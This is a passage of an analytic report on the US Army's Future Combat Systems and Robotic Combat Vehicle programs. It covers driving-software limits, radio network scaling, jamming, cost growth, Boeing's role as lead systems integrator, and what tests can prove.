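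The Army expected to need years to get the driving software right, so soldiers would steer the early robots. In a 2024 trial at Fort Irwin in California, five soldiers rode in one vehicle to control two robots. One soldier drove the vehicle, and two operated each robot. The control vehicle had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 meters of the robots in the open, and within as little as 500 meters where trees or buildings blocked the signal, according to Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (2024). The robots were meant largely to keep soldiers out of range of enemy cannon and antitank missiles, but Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who led work on the Army's combat vehicle requirements, warned that the control vehicle could end up within that range.

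A satellite link would solve the range problem but add delay. Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat vehicle programs, worried about delays of more than about 250 milliseconds. A robot moving at 20 mph travels more than 2 meters in that time, so an operator reacting to an old picture may overcorrect or fire at a point the target has left. Better driving software would reduce the data sent over the link, but the Army would still need the link because it wanted a person to control the weapons.

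### Software that stopped for speed bumps

After the Autonomous Navigation System, the Army's own laboratories developed the Robotic Technology Kernel, driving software that became the core of the Robotic Combat Vehicle's autonomy. In 2024, after more than 12 years of work, an Army convoy used a version of it on Saudi highways. The trucks drove at lower speeds, with escort vehicles and a safety operator behind the wheel at all times. The software still classified speed bumps and bridges as obstacles, and the trucks stopped or dropped out of robotic mode, according to Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024).

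The trucks misjudged what they could cross, on the kind of surface where that judgment should be easiest. Stopping unnecessarily was safer than ignoring real obstacles. But a robot that hands control back too often needs a soldier watching it constantly, which removes much of the reason for having it. The Army's engineers responded by refining the conditions under which a truck should stop or switch to manual driving.

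Companies told Breaking Defense that better commercial software already existed and that the Army was clinging to its own. Many of these critics spoke anonymously, and some had software to sell. The Senate Armed Services Committee also urged the Army to reconsider. Dean replied that the Army wanted to avoid depending on one supplier and to reuse the software in other robots. The Army's evidence about the commercial software was also discouraging. After an off-road assessment in June 2024, an official said "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy."

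That November, Dean called the technology "not that great" and said soldiers often had to step in (Minadeo, 2024, *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts*). In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service asked why the Army was about to choose a single manufacturer while off-road navigation still had such large unsolved problems. Norman had already given the Army's answer, that soldiers had to start using imperfect robots before anyone could learn what they were good for. That is a reasonable argument for buying a few cheap robots.

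### The end of the Robotic Combat Vehicle, and what followed

In early March 2025, industry sources learned that Textron's Ripsaw M3 had won the Robotic Combat Vehicle competition. At about the same time, Army leaders put the program on a list of cuts meant to free 8 percent of the budget for higher priorities. On May 1, Dean wrote to staff that the vehicle "will stop development." In Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*, an Army source objected to relying on one company and paying almost $3 million per vehicle. Two senior defense officials then confirmed the cancellation to Defense Daily (*Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*).

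The driving software was not among the reported reasons, but it probably mattered indirectly, because $3 million is a lot to pay for a robot that occupies two or three soldiers and has to stay within a couple of kilometers of them. That price is especially hard to justify for a successor to the light version, which the Army had described as expendable.

The Congressional Research Service thought the Army was changing direction, not giving up on ground robots, and the Army's later decisions support this view. In August 2025 the Army asked companies about a commercial replacement, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*. *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, from the conference organizer IDGA, gives a price limit of $650,000 per vehicle, less than a quarter of the old figure. John's (2025) *Army awards three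 OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* reports that the Army also gave three companies about $15.5 million to fit their own driving software to existing infantry vehicles, and planned to have soldiers evaluate the prototypes in May 2026.

DARPA returned to off-road autonomy in 2021 with its RACER program, which develops driving software that can be transferred between vehicles. In October 2025, Army engineers used one of the program's heavy vehicles to practice breaching obstacles at Fort Hood in Texas. DARPA now considers the software ready to hand over to military programs, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*.

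By October 2026, manufacturers were offering the Army flat-topped, four-wheeled robots that could carry almost any load, mainly for moving supplies. *AUSA 2026* (Cazalet, 2026) suggests that cost was a factor in the Army's move from tracks to wheels. But *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026) notes that many American ground robots are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys.

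Robots in the Army's Infantry Last Tactical Mile program will also start by carrying supplies, as well as bringing casualties back from the front. In August 2026 the Army chose six companies to deliver four prototypes each (Breaking Defense, *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*, 2026). It plans to have a unit assess the prototypes in early 2027 before deciding whether to start production.

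## Why the parts did not work together: the network and its load

The FCS robots needed radio links because they could not drive or fight by themselves. The lightly armored crewed vehicles relied on the same network for protection, so a slow or broken link could get people killed. GAO wrote in 2006 that almost every FCS function depended on the network.

The network was the first of three layers of protection, followed by the active protection system and the armor. If each layer independently stopped 80 percent of the attacks that reached it, 0.8 percent of attacks would get through all three. Losing the network completely would raise that to 4 percent, five times as many.

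### The layers of the network

The network itself had several layers, and programs outside FCS had to supply the radios and the wide-area links.

| Layer | Program | Job | Part of FCS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and helicopter radios | Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS), Cluster 1 | Carry voice, data and video between vehicles | No |
| Small radios | JTRS, Cluster 5 | Link soldiers, ground sensors and missile launchers | No |
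| Wide-area network | Warfighter Information Network-Tactical (WIN-T) | Connect the brigade to higher headquarters | No |
| Common operating software | System of Systems Common Operating Environment | Let programs on different machines exchange data | Yes |
| Battle command | FCS software | Plan missions and display the shared picture | Yes |

Software determined how a JTRS radio worked, so one radio could replace several older ones. The vehicle radios were to run a new waveform, or scheme for sending and routing signals, called the Wideband Networking Waveform. It was to run at 5 megabits per second or more, hundreds of times faster than the Army's existing equipment.

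That waveform needed a lot of memory and processing power, which made the radios big, heavy and hot. In June 2005 GAO reported that their projected range was 3 kilometers, while the requirement was 10. The helicopter version weighed 207 pounds against a limit of 115. The Army's ground vehicle programs agreed to mount some of the radio's hardware outside the vehicle until the contractor found a better solution.

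The smallest radios weighed about a pound and could not supply enough power or cooling to run the wideband waveform. They needed a second waveform, and the Army had not yet funded the software to connect the two.

The radio and network schedules did not match the FCS schedule either. The Army had sped up the vehicle radio by 27 months to suit its helicopter upgrades, and it began development in 2002, when none of the radio's 20 critical technologies was mature enough. The Pentagon ordered a halt to the work in 2005. In March 2006 it approved a plan to deliver JTRS in increments, which GAO thought reduced the risk. The Army planned to have its first FCS unit ready in 2015, but by early 2009 its officials expected the radios and the wide-area network to meet FCS requirements fully only in about 2017 or 2018, and only with more money and no setbacks.

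WIN-T was supposed to keep units connected by satellite while they moved. The network the Army sent to Iraq in 2004 worked only after a unit had stopped and set up its equipment. WIN-T also relied on drones to relay signals. The Army had two candidate aircraft, but one lacked funding for the relay role and the other was still a concept.

The Pentagon answered GAO's 2005 warnings by saying FCS would use technologies as they became available. Colonel Angel Colon, who managed WIN-T, said the first set of early FCS deliveries did not need it, according to Route Fifty's *GAO says Future Combat Systems pillars are on shaky ground*. This was a reasonable way to keep the first deliveries on schedule, but it meant they would provide less evidence about the network the vehicle designs depended on.

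The common operating software ran between each machine's operating system and its applications. The Army described it as similar to Microsoft Windows but many times larger. Its developers received some requirements late and delivered one version late, without functions other teams had counted on. The developers of the battle command software also received new requirements after the review meant to settle its architecture.

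These were only the largest dependencies. The Army initially identified as many as 170 outside programs that FCS would have to work with and considered up to 52 of them essential. Each had its own approved requirements and budget, which FCS managers could not easily change. For example, FCS engineers found that the JTRS radios had problems with shock and vibration on the new vehicles. In March 2008 GAO reported that work on a solution had stalled because the joint engineering talks did not include everyone affected.

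### Why a radio network slows down as it grows

A cell phone reaches the wired network in one hop, through a nearby tower. FCS had no towers, so its radios were to form a mobile ad hoc network, in which each radio also relays messages for others and the routes change as vehicles move.

One brigade's network was to have more than 5,000 nodes, or points that send and receive data, on over 1,500 radio sets. The Army had identified 3 million point-to-point information exchanges that the network had to support, an average of 600 per node. By March 2009, according to GAO, Army testers had used only 30 nodes to study how the network scaled.

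Adding radios to such a network increases its total capacity, but demand grows faster. Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar worked out the relationship in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks* (2000). Their argument for *n* radios scattered at random over an area one unit wide runs roughly as follows:

1. For every radio to stay connected, each needs a range *r* of about √(log *n* / *n*).
2. Radios close to each other cannot transmit on the same channel at once, so each transmission occupies an area of about *r*². The network can therefore carry about 1/*r*², or *n* / log *n*, transmissions at a time.
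3. A message to a randomly chosen radio has to cross much of the area. That takes about 1/*r* hops, or √(*n* / log *n*), and every hop uses a transmission.
4. Dividing the transmissions by the hops gives a total capacity of about √(*n* / log *n*). Each radio's share is that total divided by *n*, or 1/√(*n* log *n*).

Using natural logarithms, √(*n* log *n*) is about 10 for 30 radios and about 206 for 5,000, so each radio's share falls about twentyfold. Total capacity grows about eightfold, but 167 times as many radios share it. If each radio could send 200 kilobits per second in the small test, enough for low-quality video, it could send about 10 in the full brigade, enough for a compressed voice call.

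The model assumes that the radios do not move, share one channel, have the same range and send equal amounts of data to random destinations. It leaves out satellites, relay aircraft and the messages that radios exchange to find routes. The formula also describes how large networks behave, and a network of 30 radios is small.

Some of these assumptions make the model too pessimistic about FCS. Much of a brigade's traffic would have stayed within small units, and the Army planned to divide the network into smaller ones joined by gateways. If the 1,500 radio sets are the right number to compare with the 30 test nodes, each radio's share falls about tenfold rather than twentyfold. Other assumptions make it too optimistic, because radios on moving vehicles have to keep finding new routes for their traffic and hills block signals. The twentyfold figure is rough, but even a tenfold drop would make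 a 30-node test a poor basis for predicting how a brigade's network would perform.

GAO said in its March 2008 report that if the network grew beyond a certain size, a radio could even use up all its capacity relaying other radios' messages and have none left for its own.

A crowded network can still be useful if it delivers the most urgent messages first. But according to GAO, in a review reported in July 2007, the Army and Boeing, its lead systems integrator, thought the network would probably fail to get the most valuable information to the right people on time. They rated this as one of the main risks. RAND found that a shortage of bandwidth restricted the Army's plan for protecting its vehicles. The Army also scaled back its requirements for combining sensor reports, so it took longer to go from detecting a target to firing at it.

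### The software grew

Software was to control about 95 percent of what FCS did, and more than three-quarters of the code was for the network. GAO tracked the software's size with two measures. One of them, "effective" lines of code, gives less weight to reused code.

| Date of estimate | Total lines of code | Effective lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | 33.7 million | 12.8 million |
| January 2006 | 63.8 million | 17.1 million |
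| August 2007 | 95.1 million | 19.6 million |

By 2009 the total had passed 100 million. The 2007 figure was already about four times that of the next-largest military software projects, the P-8A patrol aircraft and the Joint Strike Fighter.

The near-tripling of the total overstates the extra work, because the effective lines grew by only 53 percent. The Army attributed the last increase in the total to operating system software that it had badly underestimated in 2003. Still, the first batch of software needed 6 percent more effective lines than planned, and the second was already running 17 percent over.

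One cause was that the Army was still deciding what the software should do. The FCS contractors were developing 52 major software packages at the same time, so a late requirement for one could delay several others. Developers at iRobot received requirements for their robot, which weighed less than 30 pounds, to carry a fire extinguisher and survive a direct lightning strike. GAO concluded that the Army and Boeing had overlooked how much this robot differed from the program's 2.5-ton robot.

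The Army capped software development spending at about $2.6 billion and postponed some functions to later versions to stay under the cap. This kept the early versions closer to schedule but delayed testing of the postponed functions.

### The vehicles got heavier

The Army's 2006 design for the crewed vehicles called for a basic weight of about 19 tons, to stay within the C-130's limit. Soldiers would add armor after landing, for a total of about 24 tons. The Army and its contractors then found that this armor gave too little protection against enemy fire. By March 2007 the estimated weight was 27 to 29 tons, which GAO said made C-130 transport practically impossible. The designers switched to the larger C-17.

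The Army still wanted the C-130 to be able to carry a vehicle stripped of its armor and other equipment, so the aircraft continued to limit the vehicle's design even after losing most of its value to the plan. According to RAND, the Army never changed the official limit of 38,000 pounds and relaxed other requirements to preserve it. Experts had warned against setting the limit so close to the C-130's maximum load. RAND found that the Army had used the limit partly to force designers to think differently. That may be useful in an early study, but it is a poor reason to keep a requirement that the design cannot meet.

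By 2007 program officials were considering about 950 ways to make the crewed vehicles lighter. The Army also wanted the vehicles to keep watch for several hours with their engines off. Existing batteries would last less than one hour, so the Army began to reconsider which equipment had to stay on.

The active protection system had to cover every side of the vehicle, detect a rocket in flight and launch an interceptor in time to destroy it. Fragments from the explosion could injure friendly soldiers nearby, a serious drawback for a vehicle that carries infantry. If the new lightweight armor failed its tests, the Army planned to use heavier armor and free up the weight and space elsewhere.

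Armor was the only layer the Army could strengthen with existing technology, so weaknesses in the other layers created pressure to add armor to vehicles that could carry little more weight.

### Why integration faults appear late

An integration fault is a fault in how parts work together, so engineers usually cannot find it until they connect the parts. Suppose a radio loses its link for two seconds whenever its vehicle goes behind a hill, and a mapping program resends its last message after each loss. The radio and the program each pass their own tests, but in a brigade, hundreds of vehicles could resend messages at once and overload the network.

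The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of systems. Fourteen systems can form 91 pairs, and adding 52 outside programs raises this to 2,145. Most pairs never need to exchange anything, but the Army still expected to need about 500 documents describing how one system would connect to another. It had finished only 61 by late 2007.

The Army planned to finish the detailed designs of individual systems, including the crewed vehicles, in 2009 and 2010, but it did not plan a test that included all 14 systems until fiscal year 2012. Engineers would therefore have settled how much armor a vehicle carried about two years before learning how well the network could protect it. The full battle command software was not due until 2013, the year of the production decision.

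The Army tried to find faults earlier through simulation, and Boeing's team had a laboratory in Huntington Beach, California, for connecting software and early hardware. Simulation works well when a product resembles earlier ones, because engineers can check the model against experience, but the Army had little experience with anything like FCS. In 2007 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, warned that simulations of such systems almost certainly miss important parts of the systems' behavior in the field.

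A large trial with radios mounted on ordinary trucks could have tested the scaling problem before the Army designed the vehicles. But the trial would have required hundreds of working radios, and the radio program was late.

### The case for designing everything together

The Army had a good reason to design the whole brigade at once. Its existing radios and computers came from many separate programs and often could not exchange data, so soldiers had to patch messages through several systems. GAO, the program's most persistent critic, agreed that planning the connections from the start would be significantly better than building weapons separately and networking them afterward. The same problem still arises whenever one operator has to control drones from different makers.

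Supporters also argued that early trouble is normal. In 2005 SpaceNews reported that Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had urged Congress and the Pentagon not to turn against FCS because of its problems. Lewis noted that the B-29 bomber and the SR-71 reconnaissance plane had also run into major difficulties before they proved valuable. Both programs recovered, so they do not show how many others did not. Each was also a single type of aircraft that could be useful before every other program it worked with was ready, while an FCS vehicle without its network would have faced tanks with only light armor.

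The Army's later practice supports only part of the original argument. The Army kept the goal of a shared network but, as Douglas Bush noted, no longer makes one program deliver both the network and all the vehicles. RAND found that some software methods developed for FCS had lasting value.

FCS sensibly aimed to plan the connections between its parts in advance, but its schedule also required all the parts to be ready at about the same time. Developers can agree on common standards early without building everything at once. For example, a radio that follows a published standard can go into an existing truck this year and a new vehicle later.

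### Jamming and autonomy on board

An enemy can also attack the network directly. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a radio uses, so the receiver has trouble picking out the signal. The highest data rate that a link can carry without errors is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the bandwidth, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. If the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, the link can carry 4 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. If a jammer raises the noise until it equals the signal, the limit falls to 1. In an ad hoc network, the remaining links also have to carry the traffic that the jammed ones have dropped.

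Congress asked the Pentagon how well the FCS network could withstand jamming, and how much the network could degrade before the crewed vehicles became significantly easier to destroy. GAO expected the answers to come mostly from analysis and simulation, because so little of the network existed. A separate Pentagon assessment covering jamming was due at the end of September 2009, three months after the program ended.

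The uncrewed vehicles were even more exposed because, as GAO noted, they depended completely on the network for contact with their operators. A robot that loses its link can stop, follow earlier instructions, or choose its own next action. Stopping needs almost no autonomy, but it lets an enemy disable the robot by jamming the link. Returning to base requires software that can navigate, and continuing the mission may require software that can recognize targets.

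Limited bandwidth pushes designers the same way. One second of video at 1 megabit per second takes as much capacity as 1,250 messages of 100 bytes each. A drone that can recognize a tank and send only its position puts far less load on the network than one that sends video for a person to watch.

Designers can also counter jamming with antennas that focus the signal, radios that change frequency rapidly, or a cable that unwinds behind the vehicle. These make a link harder to jam, but each has limits, and a cable can snag or snap.

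Some functions also need autonomy more than others. A supply robot that can drive without a network link is useful even if it never fires a weapon. An armed robot that loses its link can keep moving and hold its fire until the link returns. GAO warned in 2007 that commanders might severely restrict the use of weapons on moving robots if soldiers did not trust their accuracy.

Jamming creates the strongest pressure for autonomous attack in munitions that lose contact seconds before impact. A designer can have an operator choose the target while the link still works, then let software track it for the rest of the flight. If the target disappears behind a building, the munition must either abort or pick another target. Letting it pick another makes jamming a less effective defense, but the software would then choose a target when no operator could stop it.

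## How money was committed before the design was known

The Army planned to start paying for FCS production before it had tested the network its vehicles depended on. Its estimates of production costs rose by tens of billions of dollars within three years.

### What FCS was going to cost

The estimates use two kinds of dollars. Then-year dollars are what the Army expected to pay in each future year, including inflation. Constant dollars remove inflation by pricing everything in the dollars of one year, in this case 2003. An estimate in then-year dollars can rise simply because the Army decides to buy later.

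Most of the then-year totals below come from GAO, and the constant-dollar totals come from RAND. The 2007 figure and the range of independent estimates come from Route Fifty's *GAO expresses doubts about FCS path* (2007).

| Date | Estimate | Then-year dollars | Constant 2003 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | Army, at the start of development | $91.4 billion | $77.8 billion |
| Late 2005 to January 2006 | Army, after the restructuring to 18 systems | $160.7 billion | $120.2 billion |
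| 2006 | Independent Pentagon estimate | $203 billion to $234 billion | |
| March 2007 | Army | $163.7 billion | |
| 2007 to 2008 | Army, after the cut to 14 systems | $160.9 billion | $113.2 billion |
| March 2009 | Army | $159 billion | |

From 2003 to early 2006, the Army's cost estimate rose 76 percent in then-year dollars and 54 percent in constant dollars. Much of the difference between the two figures is inflation, because the new plan spread the purchases over more years.

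The program office attributed 90 to 95 percent of the increase to the Army's own decisions, such as restoring deferred systems and lengthening the schedule. That attribution understates the error in the first estimate. RAND judged the original schedule unrealistic, so a realistic estimate in 2003 would already have included some of those extra years.

The independent figures came from the Cost Analysis Improvement Group, a Pentagon office outside the Army. In April 2003, a month before development began, the group estimated that development would cost $24.8 billion in 2003 dollars, compared with the Army's estimate of $18.1 billion. By 2006 the Army's estimate had reached $26.4 billion, though for a larger program.

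The group's 2006 estimate allowed for more years and staff, slower software development, and the risk that systems supporting the network would be unavailable, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2007). The Army and the Defense Acquisition Board, the Pentagon's senior panel on weapon purchases, did not accept the higher figure, and the Pentagon let the Army use its own estimates in budget requests.

Some of the published estimates covered different costs. Government Executive's *Internal review finds cost of Army future combat program soaring* (2006) pointed out that the Army's original estimate left out personnel and operating costs, which the independent report counted. With those costs included, RAND gives a 2006 program estimate of about $230 billion in 2003 dollars and an independent one of $295 billion to $307 billion. Operations and maintenance accounted for more than half of that gap.

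The Army cited operating costs to defend the purchase price of FCS equipment. In 2008 dollars, equipment for an FCS brigade would cost about $8 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for an existing heavy brigade. The program office expected shared parts to make the new brigade 11 percent cheaper to run, but the Army's own cost office expected it to be 21 percent more expensive to run.

The 2009 estimate of $159 billion covered equipping 15 brigades, about a third of the active Army. It left out the early deliveries to existing brigades, which the Army priced at another $21 billion. It also left out the separate programs that FCS relied on, including two radio programs priced at about $33 billion in 2006. GAO also reported that the Army was considering asking for about $19 billion more for FCS itself.

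The Army had spent only a fraction of this when the program ended. RAND's total is around $14 billion. GAO reported in March 2009 that the Army had spent about 60 percent of its development money, which would be roughly $18 billion of the $30.5 billion the Army had estimated in 2006. The two totals may differ because money appears in budget tables when Congress provides it and in spending reports when the program pays it out.

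### Production money before prototypes

Concurrency means starting production, or committing money to it, before development and testing are finished. It can save years if the design is nearly settled, because the factory is ready when the tests end. But if the tests reveal a serious fault, the manufacturer may have to change the design, replace or modify its tools, and rework finished vehicles.

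The Army planned a lot of concurrency for FCS. The 60 percent it had spent by March 2009 had brought the program only to its preliminary design review. The work ahead was usually the most expensive part of development: finishing the detailed designs, building prototypes and testing them together. GAO set the Army's planned requests for production money against the state of the design at the time:

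| Budget year | Request reaches Congress | Production money | State of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2008 | $155 million | Preliminary design review a year away |
| 2010 | 2009 | $148 million | Preliminary design review due |
| 2011 | 2010 | $678 million | Most prototypes not yet delivered |
| 2012 | 2011 | $2.2 billion | Critical design review due |
| 2013 | 2012 | $5.7 billion | First large network test due later in the year |

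The 2011 budget request would have included the first money for factories to build the main FCS systems. By the 2013 production decision, the Army would have asked Congress for over $50 billion for development and production, nearly a third of the program's estimated cost.

The development budget also left little room for cost growth. The Army expected to have 18 percent of it left at the critical design review in 2011. GAO had found that development costs on weapon programs grew by an average of 28.3 percent, with 19.7 percentage points of that growth coming after the critical design review. Average growth after the review would therefore have more than doubled the cost of finishing the work.

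The Army had prepared for some of this. It included $5 billion in its estimates to cover risk and ranked its requirements so that it could drop the least important ones if costs rose. Dropping requirements would protect the budget but give the Army a less capable brigade.

Congress caused part of the overlap between development and production. It ordered the Army to field the self-propelled cannon early, and a 2008 law required eight prototypes by the end of that year and early production vehicles by fiscal 2010. The Army planned 18 of the production vehicles and began buying parts for them in 2008, while the armor and other key technologies were still immature. None of the 18 would have met the minimum requirements of the Future Combat Systems (FCS) program or been fit to deploy, so the Army intended to use them for training.

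### The lead systems integrator

As lead systems integrator, Boeing did much of the work that an Army program office would normally do and chose subcontractors jointly with the Army. Government Executive's *Officials describe risks in Army transformation program* (2007) reports that the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Kenneth Krieg, called the approach "experimental."

Army leaders told GAO that they lacked the people to manage FCS themselves. The Defense Department's civilian workforce had shrunk by 38 percent between 1989 and 2002. The Army's infantry, armor, artillery and aviation branches were also used to developing equipment separately. The Army was especially short of software and network specialists, and the team developing the network had 28 people from the integrator for every one from the Army.

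The Army also wanted to change the contractor's incentives. Defense companies usually make most of their profit in production, which gives them a reason to hurry through development. The Army thought a company that could profit from development, and might have no role in production, would put more effort into the design.

Yakovac (2007), a retired lieutenant general, ran the Army's ground combat programs when it adopted the idea. In *Early Lessons Learned from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program (FCS)*, Yakovac attributes the decision to the complexity of the requirements and denies that staffing decided it. But Yakovac also recalls that the proposal came in 2001 in an unsolicited briefing from a company already working on FCS, which suggested itself for the role. Boeing won a competition for the role the following year.

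Critics saw several conflicts of interest in Boeing's role. Boeing managed the program and also supplied two of its most important pieces of software. It assigned itself the common operating software, with the Army's approval, and awarded the display that soldiers would use to another Boeing unit after a competition. Boeing also advised the Army on how many prototypes to build and had a leading role in developmental testing, so it helped judge its own work.

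The Army had a conflict of interest too. *Big Contracts, Big Problems* (Government Executive, 2007) reports a warning from GAO's David Walker that a government that shares decisions with a contractor becomes invested in the results. An Army official who had helped choose a subcontractor would find it awkward to blame Boeing when that subcontractor fell behind. Pentagon officials outside the Army could have been more detached, but after approving the program in 2003, they never held the decision review they had promised for 18 months later.

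The contract made it hard to tie Boeing's pay to results. The Army first used an agreement exempt from standard federal purchasing rules, then replaced it with a standard contract after Congress objected. The new contract, completed in March 2006, was worth $17.5 billion, including up to about $2.3 billion in fees. It required Boeing to make its best effort, and the Army would cover Boeing's costs even if the equipment fell short.

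Boeing would have been able to earn more than 80 percent of its fees by the critical design review in 2011. The Army wanted to reward good work early, when it could still influence the design, but this left little to withhold during the later stages, when costs usually grow most. RAND also found that the Army controlled so much of the program that Boeing could always trace a problem to some government decision, so the Army found it difficult to pay less than the full fee.

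In the Army's defense, the arrangement let it veto Boeing's choice of subcontractors and insist on common engines and sensors across the vehicles. The 2006 contract also barred Boeing and its partner from competing for further FCS subcontracts. RAND credits Boeing with attracting strong companies and good people. Yakovac adds that Boeing helped with the requirements document but was never responsible for it.

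Yakovac also cites a June 2007 report that rated the program at 100 percent on cost and 99.2 percent on schedule. Such scores compare finished work with the current plan. Less than two years earlier, the Army had replaced its plan with one that cost 54 percent more in constant dollars. The scores are evidence that Boeing was keeping to the new plan, but poor evidence that the plan would produce a working brigade for the money.

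The original argument about incentives weakened when the Army decided to use Boeing for the first production work too, a change that GAO criticized in 2008. By then Congress had begun to restrict integrator contracts. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2007 limited integrators' financial interest in the systems they managed. The next year's act barred the Pentagon, starting in October 2010, from giving the integrator role on a major system to any company that wasn't already doing that job on the same system.

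### Why smaller orders cost more per vehicle

When a program's costs rise, a common response is to buy fewer. This saves less than it appears to, because some costs stay the same however many vehicles the Army orders:

unit cost = fixed cost / quantity + variable cost

Fixed cost includes design, testing and factory tools. Variable cost is the labor and material for one more vehicle. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a vehicle program has a fixed cost of $12 billion and a variable cost of $8 million per vehicle:

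| Vehicles ordered | Fixed cost per vehicle | Unit cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $4 million | $12 million | $36 billion |
| 1,500 | $8 million | $16 million | $24 billion |
| 750 | $16 million | $24 million | $18 billion |

Halving the order from 3,000 vehicles to 1,500 saves only a third of the budget and raises the unit cost by a third. Legislators who see the unit price rise from $12 million to $16 million may conclude that the program is out of control and cut it again. To halve the original budget, the Army would have to give up three-quarters of the vehicles, and each remaining one would cost twice the original price.

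The higher unit cost can also mislead. Once the Army has spent the $12 billion, each additional vehicle costs $8 million, even though the average is $16 million. Canceling at that point because of the average would be a mistake if each vehicle is worth more than $8 million. FCS had not reached that point in 2009, because most of the expensive development work and the factories were still to come.

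The Army kept its order of 15 FCS brigades but slowed its purchases from two brigades a year to one and a half, and then to one. Like a smaller order, slower production raises the cost of each vehicle, because the manufacturer has to pay for its buildings and permanent staff for more years to make the same number.

The Army also cut the equipment planned for each brigade from 18 systems to 14 in 2007, but the estimated cost in constant dollars fell by only 6 percent. The comparison is rough, because the Army kept all eight crewed vehicles and bought more of some of the remaining systems. Still, GAO noted that the Army would pay about the same total in then-year dollars, which include inflation, for less equipment.

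### Why the program was vulnerable in 2009

War, budget pressure and a change of leadership could each explain the cancellation without any technical failure. RAND's history partly supports each explanation.

Budget pressure best explains the cuts of 2007. Congress had reduced FCS funding several years running, and the Army needed money for its forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army's acquisition chief, Claude Bolton, wrote that the changes were "strictly budget driven" and did not reflect poor work by the contractors. Bolton had an interest in defending the program, but the Army did face these competing costs. Budget pressure explains less about 2009, when, according to Gates, it drove almost none of the decisions.

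RAND agreed with Gates that the wars had produced evidence against the design. The Army had assumed that a brigade built for fighting other armies would do well in any kind of conflict. Roadside bombs were the clearest counterexample, because a crew could track enemy vehicles very well and still drive over a buried bomb. RAND found that the Army was slow to accept this and left the FCS concept largely unchanged.

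A change of secretary does little to explain the cancellation of FCS, because Gates had run the Pentagon since December 2006 and had let the program continue for more than two years. The new administration in 2009 may have made cancellation easier, but the review Congress had ordered was already due that year.

The Army bought the Stryker, a wheeled armored vehicle, during the same wars. It signed the contract in November 2000 for a version of an existing Canadian vehicle, sent the first Stryker brigade to Iraq three years later, and went on to buy nearly 3,000. The Stryker shows that a new Army vehicle could succeed despite war and tight budgets. It was a much easier project than FCS, though, so its success does not show that the Army could have built FCS with better management.

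Immature technology probably hurt FCS most by delaying it. By 2009 the Army had been developing FCS for six years and still had no finished vehicle to send to the wars. Critics could point to soldiers who needed armor immediately, and supporters had little to show beyond a few early items and a plan. No failed test ended the program, and the Army might have kept it going for years by relaxing requirements. But if the technologies had been ready in 2003, Gates would have had test results to judge, and perhaps vehicles already in service.

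RAND concluded that the Army's intent was largely correct but its execution faced too many challenges. That is generous to the intent, because even a better-run program would have traded armor for information.

### Weapon buying in 2026

Several habits behind the FCS budget persist. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) describes a budget process that requires long-range funding commitments before officials fully understand whether a program makes sense. Programs compete for money, so managers have a reason to sign large contracts and spend quickly. When costs rise, the Pentagon tends to cut quantities and capabilities, and can end up paying as much or more for fewer or less capable weapons.

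The Navy's Constellation frigate program had the schedule closest to that of FCS. The Navy committed over $3.4 billion to six ships before completing the basic and functional design. In November 2025 it stopped work on four of them, and the other two were under review.

The Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, went further into production. The Army obtained nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs. It will store these units, apart from some it may use for testing.

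Fees can still reward disappointing work. The F-35 fighter program paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fees to encourage on-time delivery, but the contractor could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

GAO chose these cases to illustrate waste, so they cannot show how common it is. None is mainly an autonomy program, which suggests that the FCS budget problems had more to do with how the Pentagon buys weapons than with robots.

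GAO recommends the practices of leading commercial companies, which reconsider each product at least every six months and hold back their largest investments until they have a validated design for a basic version. The military cannot copy this completely, because it may not learn how a weapon performs against a capable enemy until a war, whereas a phone company can learn from millions of customers. But the Army could still have held back production money for FCS until the network had passed a large test.

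The Pentagon announced changes to its buying and requirements systems in November 2025, and a law passed the following month authorized the officials who manage groups of related programs to end failing ones. In June 2026, GAO said it was too soon to see results. The Pentagon had so far carried out almost none of the recommendations GAO had made since 2022 for developing weapons in smaller steps.

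## What the tests showed, and why demonstrations were not enough

The Pentagon ended Future Combat Systems (FCS) seven years before the Army planned to test a complete brigade. But in 2009 and 2010, soldiers tested the surviving equipment meant for infantry brigades, including the boxed missiles and a network kit of radios and computers. These tests are the best evidence of how FCS equipment worked for people who had not built it.

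### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The developer shows the system doing a chosen task | The task is possible | How often the system would fail |
| Simulation | A computer model replaces some or all of the system and its surroundings | How the design should behave in thousands of cases, if the model is right | Anything the modelers left out or got wrong |
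| Developmental test | Engineers look for faults and measure the system against its specification | Whether it meets the specification in controlled conditions | Whether ordinary troops can use it, and whether it helps them |
| Operational test | Ordinary troops use it on realistic missions against an opposing force | Whether it works and is useful in their hands | Rare failures, and conditions missing from the test |

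The Army relied on simulation for much of FCS. In March 2009 GAO reported that the Army had demonstrated only limited prototypes and small-scale versions of its new way of fighting. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2009, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to determine whether demonstrations, rather than simulations, had shown that the software was on track.

A demonstration uses real equipment, but the developer usually picks the task, the weather and the operators, and can rehearse until everything works.
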